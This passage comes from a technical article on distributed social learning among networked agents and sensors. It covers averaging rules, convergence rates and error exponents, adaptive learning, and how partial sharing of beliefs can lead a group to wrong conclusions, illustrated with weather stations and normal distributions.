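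$$\bar h(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\max_k\,\log\frac{L_k(\xi_k\mid\theta_0)}{L_k(\xi_k\mid\theta)}\right]$$

For cloud, station 3's evidence is $\log 9\approx 2.20$ with probability 0.9. Otherwise it points the wrong way, and the strongest evidence is the zero from the other stations. The ceiling is therefore $0.9 \times 2.20 \approx 1.98$ per round, slightly above the minimum rule's 1.76. Oukaci and colleagues could not prove that any group reaches this ceiling, and they suspect that a lower ceiling exists.

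Their result for harmonic averaging is a guaranteed minimum speed. If every agent uses an exponent between −1 and some negative number $\rho$, beliefs in a false hypothesis fall at least at the rate

$$\max_k d_k(\theta)-\frac{\beta}{|\rho|}$$

where $\beta$ is the charge for attention to others. With fixed weights, it is minus the logarithm of the smallest weight that any agent gives itself. Station 2 gives itself only 0.3, so $\beta$ is 1.20 and the guarantee is 0.55. The table has a higher figure because only station 3's own weight matters there. If attention to others fades to zero, so does $\beta$, and every agent learns at least as fast as the best-informed one would alone. The harmonic rule, with $\rho=-1$, gives the best guarantee in the family.

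For rules that lean towards arithmetic averaging, the bound is a maximum speed, equal to the *smallest* divergence in the group plus $\beta/\rho$. If all agents use such rules, their attention to others fades to zero, and one agent has no evidence against a false hypothesis, this maximum is zero, so everyone's belief in that hypothesis falls more slowly than any exponential. The uninformed agent can lower its belief only by listening to others, which it does less and less, while everyone who listens to it takes on a share of its belief. If attention fades as $t^{-0.3}$, the log-odds grow only about as fast as $t^{0.7}$. The result depends on the fading, since with fixed weights the stations' belief in cloud still falls exponentially under arithmetic averaging.

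Oukaci and colleagues illustrate the theory with a simulated committee that must decide whether a project is viable. Two engineers can detect technical failure but not excessive cost, two economists the reverse, and two managers have weak evidence on both. The project is viable. In some runs, all members switch to harmonic averaging at a meeting in round 10. The meeting brings no new evidence, but doubt then falls faster than in runs without it, and the gap keeps widening. The committee rejects technical failure at about 0.12 per round with geometric averaging, which is the mean of the members' divergences, while the rate with harmonic averaging approaches the engineers' divergence of 0.34. Without a meeting, a committee in which engineers use harmonic, economists geometric and managers arithmetic averaging also does better than one that uses only geometric averaging.

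### Central experts learn faster but gain less accuracy

Under geometric averaging, a group can learn faster by putting its best evidence in central positions. If the weather stations' gauge and light sensor trade places, the rate for cloud rises from 0.35 to 0.53, while the rates for snow and sun stay at 0.88. If the gauge trades places with the thermometer instead, the rate for cloud rises to 0.88, but the rate for snow falls to 0.35, making snow the slowest hypothesis.

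Scala and colleagues argue that such rates are a poor measure of performance. An agent chooses the hypothesis with the highest belief. If it squares all its beliefs and rescales them, its beliefs in false hypotheses fall twice as fast, but the ranking of the hypotheses doesn't change, so the agent makes the same mistakes. They use the same trick to construct a method that keeps only one bit of each reading and still rejects false hypotheses faster than the exact Bayesian calculation on the full readings. The scaling condition of Oukaci and colleagues rules out this trick, but their rates also measure only how fast beliefs fall.

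Scala and colleagues therefore look at the probability of choosing a wrong hypothesis, which falls roughly as $e^{-Et}$, where $E$ is the *error exponent*. Suppose the three agents with centralities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 must decide between two normal distributions, and one agent, the expert, has a divergence of 1 while the others have 0.1. Moving the expert from the least central position to the most central nearly doubles the rate at which the false belief falls, from 0.28 to 0.55. The error exponent rises only from 0.265 to 0.288, because the expert's noise gets more weight along with its evidence. A central computer with all the data would reach an error exponent of 0.300.

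Geometric averaging matches the central computer's exponent if all agents are equally central and their observations are independent. When centralities differ, each agent $k$ can raise its likelihood to the power $1/v(k)$, which gives everyone's evidence the same weight.

### What remains of the gap to a central computer

Two methods with the same error exponent can still differ by a constant factor, as $e^{-t}$ and $100e^{-t}$ do. Scala and colleagues calculated this factor exactly for two hypotheses with normally distributed, independent data. For $K$ equally central agents who use geometric averaging, the ratio of agent $k$'s error probability to the central computer's tends to

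$$e^{\varepsilon_k}\cosh\left(\frac{q-K\bar q}{2}\right),\qquad \varepsilon_k=\frac14\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\sum_j\bigl(K[A^n](j,k)-1\bigr)^2 d_j$$

Here $q$ is the log-odds between the hypotheses before any data, and $\bar q$ is the average of the agents' starting log-odds. The first factor measures how long each agent's data take to spread evenly. In a simulated network of ten agents, this factor ranged from 1.04 for the best-placed agent to 1.47 for the worst-placed.

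The second factor increases errors when agents start with the correct prior. Averaging divides the evidence by $K$ but leaves the shared starting belief at full strength, so the prior gets $K$ times the weight it should have relative to the evidence. If one hypothesis is true 65 per cent of the time and ten agents all start with a belief of 0.65 in it, they make about eight times as many errors as necessary, however much data they collect. Starting at 0.5 leads to only 5 per cent more errors than the minimum, and starting at about 0.515 achieves the minimum.

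Scala and colleagues also simulated the competing rules on a problem with three hypotheses. Arithmetic averaging made far more errors than geometric averaging. The minimum rule also did worse than geometric averaging at almost every moment, even on a star network with one informed agent at the centre, where its advocates had found it superior based on how fast beliefs converge. The informed agent did as well as possible, but the agents around it did not. Scala and colleagues did not test harmonic averaging, so their results don't show whether its speed brings fewer errors.

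Could a cleverer rule close the gap altogether? Carpentiero, Scala and colleagues (2026), in *A Fundamental Limit in Decentralized Decision-Making*, proved that none can if messages travel one link per round and observations are independent. Let $d_{jk}$ be the number of links on the shortest path from agent $j$ to agent $k$, minus one. At time $t$, agent $k$ can know nothing about agent $j$'s last $d_{jk}$ observations. Even with perfect use of everything else, its error probability stays above the central computer's by a constant factor. With two normal distributions and a divergence of $d$ for every agent, the factor is

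$$\exp\left(\frac{d}{4}\sum_j d_{jk}\right)$$

Equivalently, the agent always runs a fixed number of rounds behind the central computer. If all agents are equally informed, this delay is the average of the distances $d_{jk}$. Otherwise, the average gives more weight to agents with more evidence. Waiting does not shorten the delay, because the central computer keeps learning too.

The delay depends heavily on the network. In a ring where each agent hears only one other, it grows in proportion to the number of agents, from about 11 rounds for 25 agents to about 24 for 50. For the ring of 25, with a divergence of 0.05, the formula gives about 31 times the central computer's errors, although the gap is about two orders of magnitude according to the paper's text. In a random network of 50 agents with about four links each, the delay is less than two rounds and grows only logarithmically. Carpentiero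 and colleagues also simulated 50 agents of whom only five could distinguish all three hypotheses. An agent surrounded by these five lost less than one far away from them.

Agents can reach the limit if they forward every likelihood they receive, labelled with the agent it came from. They don't have to reveal their raw data or their models, but they must keep track of each agent's contributions. Geometric averaging, which overwrites a single belief, does not in general reach the limit.

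### When the truth changes

Agents that have become certain of one hypothesis are slow to respond if the true hypothesis changes. Bordignon, Matta and Sayed (2020), in *Adaptive Social Learning*, simulated ten agents whose data pointed to sunny weather at first and to rain from round 200. Under ordinary geometric learning, the agent they plotted stayed with "sunny" until about round 350, moved to "cloudy", and settled on "rainy" only around round 550. Log-odds that have grown for $T$ rounds need about another $T$ rounds to fall back to zero if the evidence is equally strong in both directions.

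Their remedy is to discount the past. In each round, an agent raises its old belief to the power $1-\delta$ and the new likelihood to the power $\delta$, where $\delta$ is a small number, and rescales:

$$\psi_k(\theta)\propto\mu_k(\theta)^{1-\delta}\,L_k(\xi\mid\theta)^{\delta}$$

Geometric averaging follows as usual. The weight of each observation is then multiplied by $1-\delta$ each round, so the log-odds no longer grow without limit. After the truth changes, they take about $(\log 2)/\delta$ rounds to cross zero. For the normal distributions with means 0 and 0.5, if the truth switches after 1,000 rounds, ordinary agents take about 1,000 more rounds to follow. Adaptive agents take about 69 with $\delta=0.01$ and about 7 with $\delta=0.1$, however long the old truth lasted.

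The drawback is that the agents never stop making mistakes, because their log-odds keep fluctuating around the centrality-weighted divergence. Here that is 0.125, which corresponds to a belief of only 0.53 in the truth. If agents leave the likelihood at full strength, the log-odds are $1/\delta$ times larger and the decisions are the same. Bordignon and colleagues proved that, with independent agents, the steady-state error probability falls exponentially in $1/\delta$. Halving $\delta$ therefore roughly squares the error probability but doubles the switching time. For the three-agent network, their normal approximation gives an error of about 4 per cent with $\delta=0.1$ and less than one in ten million with $\delta=0.01$.

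This method still assumes that the agents know the likelihoods and that these do not change. *Doubly Adaptive Social Learning* (Carpentiero, Bordignon and colleagues, 2025) removes both assumptions. Its agents receive labelled examples alongside the data they must classify, and use them to keep correcting their models in small steps of constant size. Once the effects of the last change have died out, each agent's error probability is at most of the order of $\delta$ and the step sizes. This guarantee is weaker than the exponential one for known models.

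In a test of the method, nine agents each saw one patch of a picture and had to decide together whether it showed a car, an aeroplane or a truck. The initial training set contained no red cars. When red cars appeared, about 5,000 rounds in, a group whose models were fixed after training often mistook them for trucks, since it had seen many red trucks. The doubly adaptive group, which by then was also receiving labelled pictures of red cars, adjusted within a few rounds.

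## Sharing the belief about one hypothesis only

All the agents described so far tell their neighbours everything they believe, which people seldom do. Matta, Bordignon and Sayed, in *Social Learning* (2025), describe a group that exchanges reviews of one brand and says nothing about two competing brands, although each member has a private opinion of all three. The same restriction is useful in engineering because a sensor that sends one number per round uses less bandwidth than one that sends its whole belief.

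Under *partial sharing*, agents pass on only their belief in one hypothesis, the *shared hypothesis*. They should become certain of it if it is true. If it is false, their belief in it should fall to zero, but they need not find out which other hypothesis is true. Bordignon and colleagues proved that the group almost always succeeds when the shared hypothesis is true. When it is false, the group can still become certain of it, even if every agent has correct models and enough data to find the truth alone.

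### Filling in what the neighbours leave out

Geometric averaging needs a full belief from every neighbour, so the receivers have to fill in the missing numbers. The simplest rule accepts the neighbour's belief in the shared hypothesis $s$ and spreads the remainder evenly over the others. With $H$ hypotheses in all, the filled-in belief is

$$\hat\psi_l(\theta)=\begin{cases}\psi_l(s) & \text{if }\theta=s\\[4pt] \dfrac{1-\psi_l(s)}{H-1} & \text{if }\theta\neq s\end{cases}$$

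Each round then has three steps. First, each agent updates its beliefs on its own observation by Bayes' rule. Next, it shares its belief in $s$, and the receivers fill in the sender's beliefs in the other hypotheses. Finally, each agent takes the geometric average of the filled-in beliefs.

Suppose an agent in the problem with hypotheses A, B and C assigns them probabilities 0.6, 0.39 and 0.01, and agents share only their belief in B. The neighbours receive 0.39 and reconstruct the sender's beliefs as 0.305, 0.39 and 0.305. They don't learn that the sender has nearly ruled out C, and B looks like the sender's favourite even though the sender favours A.

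Cirillo, Bordignon and colleagues (2023) point out in *Memory-Aware Social Learning under Partial Information Sharing* that the even split is the maximum-entropy choice, meaning that it assumes nothing beyond the number received. They call the rule memoryless because it discards the evidence that agents have accumulated about the unshared hypotheses. Agents apply the rule even to their own beliefs, so the agent above replaces its belief with 0.305, 0.39 and 0.305 before averaging, although it had nearly ruled out C. The remedies in the next section, such as the own-belief rule and filling in from memory, address this loss of evidence.

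### Many hypotheses become two

Every filled-in belief gives the same value to all the unshared hypotheses, so the geometric average of these beliefs does too. From the end of the first round, each agent therefore believes equally in every unshared hypothesis, regardless of its initial beliefs and later observations. If its belief in one of them goes to zero, its belief in all of them does.

This makes the next application of Bayes' rule very simple. Before the observation $\xi$ arrives, agent $k$ holds a belief of $(1-\mu_k(s))/(H-1)$ in each unshared hypothesis. After it, the agent's total belief in all of them together is proportional to

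$$\sum_{\tau\neq s}\frac{1-\mu_k(s)}{H-1}\,L_k(\xi\mid\tau)=\bigl(1-\mu_k(s)\bigr)\,\bar L_k(\xi),\qquad \bar L_k(\xi)=\frac{1}{H-1}\sum_{\tau\neq s}L_k(\xi\mid\tau)$$

The agent would get the same result if it had only two hypotheses, $s$ and one alternative with likelihood $\bar L_k$. The averaging step also works as if there were only these two. In each filled-in belief, the odds of $s$ against any one unshared hypothesis are $H-1$ times the odds of $s$ against all of them combined. This factor is the same for every neighbour, so it cancels, and each agent's new odds of $s$ against the rest are the weighted geometric mean of its neighbours' odds.

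Bordignon and colleagues conclude that partial sharing with this rule is ordinary geometric learning on two hypotheses, the shared one and a rival, $\bar s$. The rival is the even mixture of all the unshared hypotheses and is not itself one of the original hypotheses. If the weather stations share their belief in cloud, the rival describes a world in which the weather is drawn at random from sun, rain and snow before every reading. When it is raining, both cloud and this rival are false, but the group still has to settle on one of them.

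### The dividing line

Under geometric learning, as an earlier section showed, the log-odds of one hypothesis against another grow per round by the difference between their centrality-weighted divergences, even if both are false. From the second round on, that result applies to $s$ and its rival. If $\lambda_{k,i}$ is agent $k$'s log-odds for $s$ against $\bar s$ after round $i$, then

$$\frac{\lambda_{k,i}}{i}\;\longrightarrow\;d_{\text{ave}}(\bar s)-d_{\text{ave}}(s)$$

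for every agent $k$, where $d_{\text{ave}}(\bar s)$ is the rival's weighted divergence from the truth. It is finite whenever the ordinary divergences are, because it can't exceed their average over the unshared hypotheses. If the shared hypothesis has the larger weighted divergence, the log-odds go to minus infinity and everyone rejects it. If it has the smaller one, everyone becomes certain of it. Starting beliefs make no difference as long as they are positive. If the two are equal, the beliefs typically keep swinging.

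### The running example

In the simplest version of the problem with means 0, 0.5 and 5, A is true and every agent has the correct model for all three hypotheses. Because the agents are identical, their centralities don't matter.

| Shared hypothesis | Its divergence | The rival's divergence | Growth of its log-odds per round | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (true) | 0 | 0.81 | +0.81 | All accept A |
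| B (false) | 0.125 | 0.68 | +0.55 | All accept B, wrongly |
| C (false) | 12.5 | 0.03 | −12.47 | All reject C |

The rival's divergence has no closed formula, because it involves the logarithm of a sum, but it is easy to compute numerically. When the group shares B, for example, the rival mixes A and C, and its divergence is

$$d(\bar s)=\log 2-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+e^{5x-12.5}\right)\right]\approx 0.693-0.017=0.676$$

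where $x$ is a reading from a normal distribution with mean 0. As a check on the method, Bordignon and colleagues print two such figures for a similar problem with means 0, 0.2 and 1. The shared hypothesis's divergence minus the rival's is −0.091 when the group shares the second hypothesis and 0.494 when it shares the third. Numerical integration gives −0.091 and 0.495.

The $\log 2$ accounts for the error. Hardly any reading looks like it came from C, so an even mixture of A and C gives a typical reading about half the likelihood that A alone does. Relative to A, each reading therefore cuts the odds of the mixture by a factor of about two and the odds of B by a factor of only 1.13 on average, so B gains on the mixture in every round.

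Suppose that all agents start with a belief of one third in each hypothesis and see a reading of exactly 0, the most likely value under A, in every round. After the first reading, Bayes' rule gives them beliefs of 0.53 in A, 0.47 in B and almost nothing in C. The agents then share only their belief in B, and the rest is split evenly between A and C, which gives 0.27, 0.47 and 0.27. Their belief in B is 0.61 after the second reading and 0.73 after the third, and after ten rounds the odds for B are about 147 to 1. In each round, the split moves half of the belief in A to C, and the next reading reduces that half to almost nothing.

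Bordignon and colleagues also simulated the version with ten agents whose instruments have blind spots. The agent they plotted accepted A, wrongly accepted B and rejected C, as the theorem predicts. If the ten were equally central, the weighted divergence would be 0.0875 for B and about 0.21 for the mixture of A and C. The error comes entirely from agents 1 to 3, whose readings fit A and B equally well but are incompatible with C, so they count against the mixture by 0.68 per round. The other seven agents' readings count against B, but only by 0.09 to 0.125 per round. With the relative weights within each group unchanged, the network would reject B only if agents 1 to 3 held less than about a seventh of the total centrality.

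Giving more weight to one's own belief doesn't help under this rule. In the simulated network, all agents give themselves the same weight and divide the rest equally among their neighbours. The outcome depends only on the centralities and divergences, and raising the self-weight from 0.5 to 0.9 doesn't change the centralities.

### When the shared hypothesis is true

If the group shares the true hypothesis, its divergence is zero and the log-odds grow by $d_{\text{ave}}(\bar s)$, which can't be negative. It is positive if at least one agent's data differ even slightly from what the even mixture predicts, and then everyone learns the truth. The other agents can't prevent this, because no agent's observations count against the truth on average. When the shared hypothesis is false, some agents' observations can favour it over the rival, so the outcome depends on the balance of evidence across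 the whole network.

The condition fails only if the truth matches the even mixture for every agent. Suppose a coin is fair and the two false hypotheses put the chance of heads at 0.4 and 0.6. Their even mixture also gives heads a chance of 0.5. Agents who share only their belief that the coin is fair then gain no evidence from any toss, and that belief settles at a value that depends only on their starting beliefs. Under full sharing, they would learn the truth.

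Bordignon and colleagues regard an exact match as an unlucky coincidence. Cirillo and colleagues support this by showing that, when likelihoods are drawn at random and there are more possible observations than hypotheses an agent can distinguish from the truth, the true likelihood has zero probability of equaling any mixture, even or uneven, of the likelihoods under those hypotheses. In practice, a near match can still make learning very slow. If the second false hypothesis is 0.61 instead of 0.6, the mixture is 0.505 and the group learns that the coin is fair, but the log-odds grow by only 0.00005 per toss. With full sharing, the log-odds against the false hypothesis that is slower to reject would grow by 0.02 per toss, about 400 times as fast.

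The condition can hold where global identifiability fails. Suppose that it is raining and the gauge at station 3 is broken, so no station can tell rain from cloud. If the stations share their beliefs about rain, they all become certain of rain, at 0.15 per round, because the mixture of sun, cloud and snow still fits the thermometer and the light sensor worse than rain does. If they share their beliefs about cloud instead, they become certain of cloud, also at 0.15 per round. The hypothesis they share therefore determines which one they become certain of. A group that had to reject every false hypothesis would still need global identifiability, and enough distance between each false hypothesis and the truth.

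### How much distance is enough

The rival's divergence depends on all the likelihoods, but a simple bound on it does not. Suppose that the shared hypothesis is false. The truth is then one of the $H-1$ hypotheses in the mixture, and since likelihoods can't be negative, the mixture gives every observation at least a fraction $1/(H-1)$ of the likelihood that the truth gives it:

$$\bar L_k(\xi)\;\ge\;\frac{L_k(\xi\mid\theta_0)}{H-1}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \log\frac{L_k(\xi\mid\theta_0)}{\bar L_k(\xi)}\;\le\;\log(H-1)$$

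This holds for each observation, so it also holds for each agent's average over observations and for the weighted average across agents, which gives $d_{\text{ave}}(\bar s)\le\log(H-1)$. A group always rejects a false shared hypothesis whose weighted divergence exceeds $\log(H-1)$, whatever the other hypotheses are.

With two hypotheses, the bound is $\log 1=0$, so the group rejects the false hypothesis if at least one agent can distinguish it from the truth. Wrong convergence of this kind can happen only with three or more hypotheses. With two, sharing the belief in one also reveals the belief in the other, so partial sharing is the same as full sharing.

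With three hypotheses the bound is 0.693. In the running example, the divergence for the rival of B is 0.676, close to the bound, because C is so far from the truth that it adds almost nothing to the mixture. When the unshared hypotheses are all near the truth, the average of their divergences is a better bound. For the rival of C, which mixes A and B, this average is 0.0625 and the actual divergence is 0.03. For the rival of B, the average is 6.25, far above 0.693.

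For normal distributions with variance one, a divergence of $\log(H-1)$ corresponds to a distance of $\sqrt{2\log(H-1)}$ between the means. That is 1.18 with three hypotheses, 2.15 with eleven and 3.03 with 101. Suppose that the truth has mean 0, the shared hypothesis has mean 3, and the other 99 hypotheses lie very far away. A typical reading makes the shared hypothesis 90 times less likely relative to the truth. But in every round the even split divides the remaining belief among 100 hypotheses, and the next reading eliminates 99 of them, so the truth loses a factor of 100 each time. The group therefore slowly becomes certain of the shared hypothesis, although any member could have refuted it alone with a handful of readings.

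Adding absurd hypotheses to the list does no harm under full sharing, because the first few observations rule them out for good. When agents share their belief about only one hypothesis, however, each absurd addition makes it easier for the group to accept that hypothesis even if it is false. In the running example, the group would correctly reject B if C were not on the list.

The stations may still reject a false hypothesis whose weighted divergence is below the bound. If it is raining and the gauge works, the weighted divergence of cloud is only 0.35, well below $\log 3\approx 1.10$, but the stations reject cloud because the mixture of rain, sun and snow has a divergence of just 0.19. Cloud's divergence comes entirely from station 3, which has a centrality of 0.2 and the only instrument that can tell cloud from rain. The mixture's divergence is the same at all three stations, so changing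 the centralities affects only the divergence of cloud. If station 3's centrality were below about 0.106, all three stations would become certain of cloud, even though station 3's gauge would still report rain or snow nine times out of ten. Under full sharing, any positive centrality for station 3 would be enough for the stations to reject cloud.

### Why a partial answer can come sooner

In the running example, agents who share their full beliefs reject B at a rate of 0.125 per round, so they need about 55 rounds to reach odds of 1,000 to 1 for A over B. Agents who share only A reach the same odds for A against everything else in about nine rounds. Bordignon and colleagues also saw partial sharing overtake full sharing in their simulations.

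The extra speed comes from the same $\log 2$ that led the group to accept B, not from better evidence, since the readings are the same in both cases. When the group shares A, the split moves half of the remaining belief from B to C in every round, and the next reading eliminates that half. The rate is therefore about $0.125+0.693$, less a small correction, and most of it doesn't depend on how well A fits the data.

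If B were true and the agents still shared A, the divergence of A would be 0.125 and that of its rival, the mixture of B and C, would be about 0.66. The group would become certain of A at a rate of 0.53 per round. So when these agents share A, they become certain of it whether A or B is true, and an observer can conclude from their certainty only that C is false. Bordignon and colleagues compare such speed with that of a system that always accepts the hypothesis put to it, which is instantly right when the hypothesis is true and always wrong otherwise.

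Wrong beliefs also form quickly. Agents who share B when A is true reach odds of 1,000 to 1 for B in about 14 rounds, while a group with full sharing would take much longer to reach the same odds against B. The journal version, *Partial Information Sharing Over Social Learning Networks* (2023), notes that the network can be deceived when the shared hypothesis is close enough to the truth. This can happen even though all agents report their beliefs honestly, and whoever picks the shared hypothesis decides whether the group believes A or B.

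Partial sharing can be slower than full sharing, even when it leads to the truth. If the weather stations share only their belief about rain on a rainy day, the log-odds for rain grow by 0.27 per round. Under full sharing, the stations reject even cloud, the slowest false hypothesis to be rejected, at 0.35 per round. Each false state disagrees with rain on only one or two instruments. The mixture of false states spreads these disagreements over all the instruments, so its predictions are closer to those of rain than the predictions of any single false state are.

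### What agents know after a rejection

When a group rejects the shared hypothesis, each agent's belief in every other hypothesis tends to $1/(H-1)$. In the running example, once the agents have rejected C, their beliefs in A and B settle at one half each, however long they keep observing, even though any one of them could have told A from B by observing alone. At the start of each round, an agent leans towards A or B according to its latest reading, but the even split removes the difference before the next reading arrives, so the agent never has more than one reading's worth of evidence on the question.

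One might try to get around this with a separate run for each hypothesis. Where the dividing line falls on the right side every time, it works. On a rainy day, the weather stations would accept rain and reject the other three states, as the following figures show:

| Shared state | Its weighted divergence | The rival's weighted divergence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0 | 0.27 | All accept rain |
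| Cloud | 0.35 | 0.19 | All reject cloud |
| Sun | 0.88 | 0.13 | All reject sun |
| Snow | 0.88 | 0.18 | All reject snow |

In the running example, the three runs contradict one another. The group ends the run on A certain that A is true and the run on B certain that B is true. It reaches a conclusion that doesn't depend on the choice of topic only in the run on C. An observer who saw all three results could tell that there was an error, but not whether it was in the run on A or the run on B.

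## Remedies: own beliefs, memory and changing the shared hypothesis

The simple rule goes wrong because the even split discards evidence the agents already have. Researchers have tried three remedies: agents keep their own full beliefs when they average, use memory to fill in what their neighbours leave out, or keep changing the hypothesis they share.

### Keeping one's own full belief

An agent has no need to guess at its own beliefs. Under the *own-belief rule*, which Bordignon and colleagues proposed alongside the simple one, an agent still fills in its neighbours' beliefs $\hat\psi_l$ with the even split but uses its own belief $\psi_k$ in full:

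$$\mu_k(\theta)\;\propto\;\psi_k(\theta)^{a(k,k)}\prod_{l\neq k}\hat\psi_l(\theta)^{a(l,k)}$$

Unlike under the simple rule, the self-weight $a(k,k)$ now affects the outcome. The filled-in beliefs treat all unshared hypotheses alike, so in each round the agent keeps only a fraction $a(k,k)$ of its log-odds between any two of them. After ten rounds, an observation has a thousandth of its original weight if the self-weight is 0.5, and about a third if it is 0.9.

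The running example shows why this helps. Suppose that A is true, that the group shares B, and that all agents have the right models and the same self-weight $a$. The first few readings rule out C, and because each agent now remembers this, C stays ruled out in its own belief. The even split still spoils the neighbours' beliefs, but these have a total weight of only $1-a$. The log-odds of A against B therefore change per round by

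$$0.125-(1-a)\log 2$$

With a self-weight of 0.5 this is −0.22 and the group becomes certain of B, but with 0.9 it is +0.06 and the group rejects B. The outcome switches at a self-weight of about 0.82.

Bordignon and colleagues found the same switch when they simulated the version with ten agents and blind spots. The group wrongly accepted B with self-weights of 0.5 and rejected it with 0.9. If the ten agents were equally central, the log-odds against B would fall by about 0.03 per round in the first case and rise by about 0.06 in the second. In another simulation, where the readings could take only three values, the group accepted the hypothesis nearest the truth with self-weights of 0.7 and rejected it with 0.95.

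No single self-weight is safe for every problem. If B had a mean of 0.1 instead of 0.5, its divergence would be 0.005, and the agents would need self-weights above 0.99 to reject it, so they would give almost no weight to one another's beliefs. A designer who doesn't know the truth can't know how close the shared hypothesis is to it, or therefore how high to set the weights.

When the group shares the true hypothesis, the rule is slower than the simple rule. If the agents share A with self-weights of 0.5, the log-odds for A grow by 0.47 per round, compared with 0.81 under the simple rule and 0.125 under full sharing. Bordignon and colleagues found the same order in their simulations.

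### What the theorems decide and what they leave open

For the simple rule there is an exact dividing line between success and error. For the own-belief rule Bordignon and colleagues have only two sufficient conditions, with a gap between them. If the shared hypothesis $s$ is false, all agents reject it when its weighted divergence is larger than the average for the unshared hypotheses:

$$d_{\text{ave}}(s)>\frac{1}{H-1}\sum_{\tau\neq s}d_{\text{ave}}(\tau)$$

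All agents become certain of it when

$$d_{\text{ave}}(s)<d_{\text{ave}}(\bar s)-\sum_k a(k,k)\bigl[d_k(\bar s)+v(k)M\bigr]$$

Here $\bar s$ is the even mixture of the unshared hypotheses, the rival from the previous section, and $M$ is the most that a single observation can change any agent's log-odds between two unshared hypotheses.

The condition for success is stricter than necessary. On a rainy day, the weather stations meet it if they share their belief in sun, since 0.88 is more than the average of 0, 0.35 and 0.88. If they share their belief in cloud, they don't meet it, since 0.35 is less than the average of 0.59. The theorem then doesn't guarantee success, although even the simple rule rejects cloud in that case.

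The condition for error has limited use. With normal distributions, $M$ is infinite, so the condition never applies. Where $M$ is finite, the rival's divergence cannot exceed $M$, so the right-hand side is zero or negative whenever every self-weight is at least 0.5, and no false hypothesis can meet the condition. The errors in both simulations therefore fall in the undecided range, including the one with three-valued readings, where $M$ is finite. Bordignon and colleagues list this gap as an open problem.

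If the shared hypothesis is true, the own-belief rule makes everyone certain of it, provided that for at least one agent, no mixture of the hypotheses it can reject matches the distribution of its data. The simple rule requires only that the even mixture not match. The own-belief rule needs the stricter condition because an agent's beliefs in the unshared hypotheses keep fluctuating, so its forecasts may use any mixture of them. Normal and exponential distributions always satisfy this condition, but coin flips may not. If a coin is fair and the false hypotheses put the chance of heads at 0.4 and 0.61, the even mixture gives 0.505, but a mixture with a weight of about 0.52 on the first hypothesis gives exactly 0.5.

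An agent that has rejected the shared hypothesis still does not learn which of the others is true, though it does better than under the simple rule. If the group in the running example shares and rejects C, an agent with a self-weight of 0.9 favours A over B about 86 per cent of the time, however long it observes.

### Filling the gaps from memory

The rule of Cirillo and colleagues removes the even split altogether. When agent $k$ hears its neighbour's belief in the shared hypothesis, it accepts that number and divides the remainder among the other hypotheses in proportion to its *own* current beliefs in them:

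$$\hat\psi_{lk}(\theta)=\begin{cases}\psi_l(s) & \text{if }\theta=s\\[4pt] \dfrac{\psi_k(\theta)}{1-\psi_k(s)}\,\bigl(1-\psi_l(s)\bigr) & \text{if }\theta\neq s\end{cases}$$

Suppose an agent holds beliefs of 0.6, 0.39 and 0.01 in A, B and C, and a neighbour reports 0.5 for B. The simple rule would split the remaining 0.5 equally between A and C. The *memory-aware* rule gives A 0.492 and C 0.008, because the agent considers A sixty times as likely as C. When the agent applies the formula to its own report, it gets back its own belief unchanged, so the memory-aware rule already includes the benefit of the own-belief rule.

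Averaging no longer changes the odds between any two unshared hypotheses. Only the agent's own observations do, and this evidence keeps its full weight over time. Each agent rules out every unshared hypothesis that it could have ruled out alone, and the agents together determine whether the shared hypothesis is true.

Cirillo and colleagues proved that if the shared hypothesis is false, every agent's belief in it tends to zero, however close that hypothesis is to the truth. The result requires global identifiability, and no agent's data under the truth may match a mixture of the hypotheses that agent can reject. In the running example, the group rejects B at a rate of 0.125 per round, the same as under full sharing.

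If the shared hypothesis is true, the agents all settle on the same belief in it, but it may be well short of certainty. Let $\rho_k$ be the total initial belief of agent $k$ in the false hypotheses that it can't tell from the truth, divided by its initial belief in the truth. With equal starting beliefs, $\rho_k$ is just the number of such hypotheses. The belief in the truth tends to

$$\frac{1}{1+\rho},\qquad \rho=\prod_k\rho_k^{\,v(k)}$$

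An agent's observations cannot alter its odds between the truth and the hypotheses it can't tell from the truth. Averaging alters these odds for individual agents but preserves the centrality-weighted mean of their logarithms. This mean determines the limit, because once the agents have discarded every other hypothesis and agree on their belief in the truth, they must all have the odds it gives. If even one agent could find the truth alone, its $\rho_k$ is zero, so $\rho$ is zero and every agent becomes certain of the truth.

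### Why the highest belief can be the wrong choice

Suppose it is raining and the weather stations, which start with a belief of 0.25 in each state, share their belief in rain. Stations 1 and 2 each have two false states they can't tell from rain, and station 3 has one. With centralities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, $\rho$ is $2^{0.5}\times 2^{0.3}\times 1^{0.2}\approx 1.74$, and every station's belief in rain settles at 0.365.

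| Station | Rain | Sun | Cloud | Snow | Highest belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.365 | 0.318 | 0.318 | 0 | Rain |
| 2 | 0.365 | 0 | 0.318 | 0.318 | Rain |
| 3 | 0.365 | 0 | 0 | 0.635 | Snow |

Station 3 has the best instrument but would choose wrongly. Alone, it would have stayed undecided between rain and snow. The other stations have more hypotheses left to consider, so they pull its belief in rain down, and its belief in snow rises by the same amount. In general, this rule misleads the agents who are less confused than the network average.

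Agents can decide whether to accept the shared hypothesis by comparing their belief in it with a fixed threshold. That belief tends to zero if the hypothesis is false and to $1/(1+\rho)$ if it is true, so any threshold between these limits works in the long run. Agents don't need to know $\rho$ to choose one, because Cirillo and colleagues show that a threshold just below the smallest initial belief that any agent has in any hypothesis is always low enough. If all beliefs start out equal, this threshold is just below $1/H$, which is 0.25 for the stations. All three stations then accept rain if they share it, and reject sun, cloud or snow if they share one of those instead.

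Cirillo and colleagues also simulated 20 agents and ten hypotheses, nine of them false. Ten agents could not distinguish four of the false hypotheses from the truth, five could not distinguish eight, and five could not distinguish two. The geometric mean of these numbers across the 20 agents is four, and the belief in the truth settled at 1/5 as predicted, above the threshold of 1/10. When one agent received data that ruled out every false hypothesis, all 20 became certain of the truth.

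The threshold works only for agents who know how the rule treats the shared hypothesis and how low everyone's starting beliefs were. It is reasonable to expect this of sensors, but people who assume their strongest opinion is right would make station 3's mistake. Global identifiability is still necessary, so a broken gauge would make this rule fail too.

### Changing the topic

In the remaining remedy, agents still send one number per round, but the hypothesis it refers to can change. Kayaalp, Bordignon and Sayed (2022), in *Social Opinion Formation and Decision Making Under Communication Trends*, took their motivation from social media, where users move together from one topic to the next. They plot weekly counts of tweets about two Swiss mobile operators, Swisscom and Sunrise, to show how attention shifts. In their model, a random draw picks one hypothesis as the *trending topic* in each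 round, and every agent shares its belief in that hypothesis. Sensors could do the same without a central controller if they all had the same random key.

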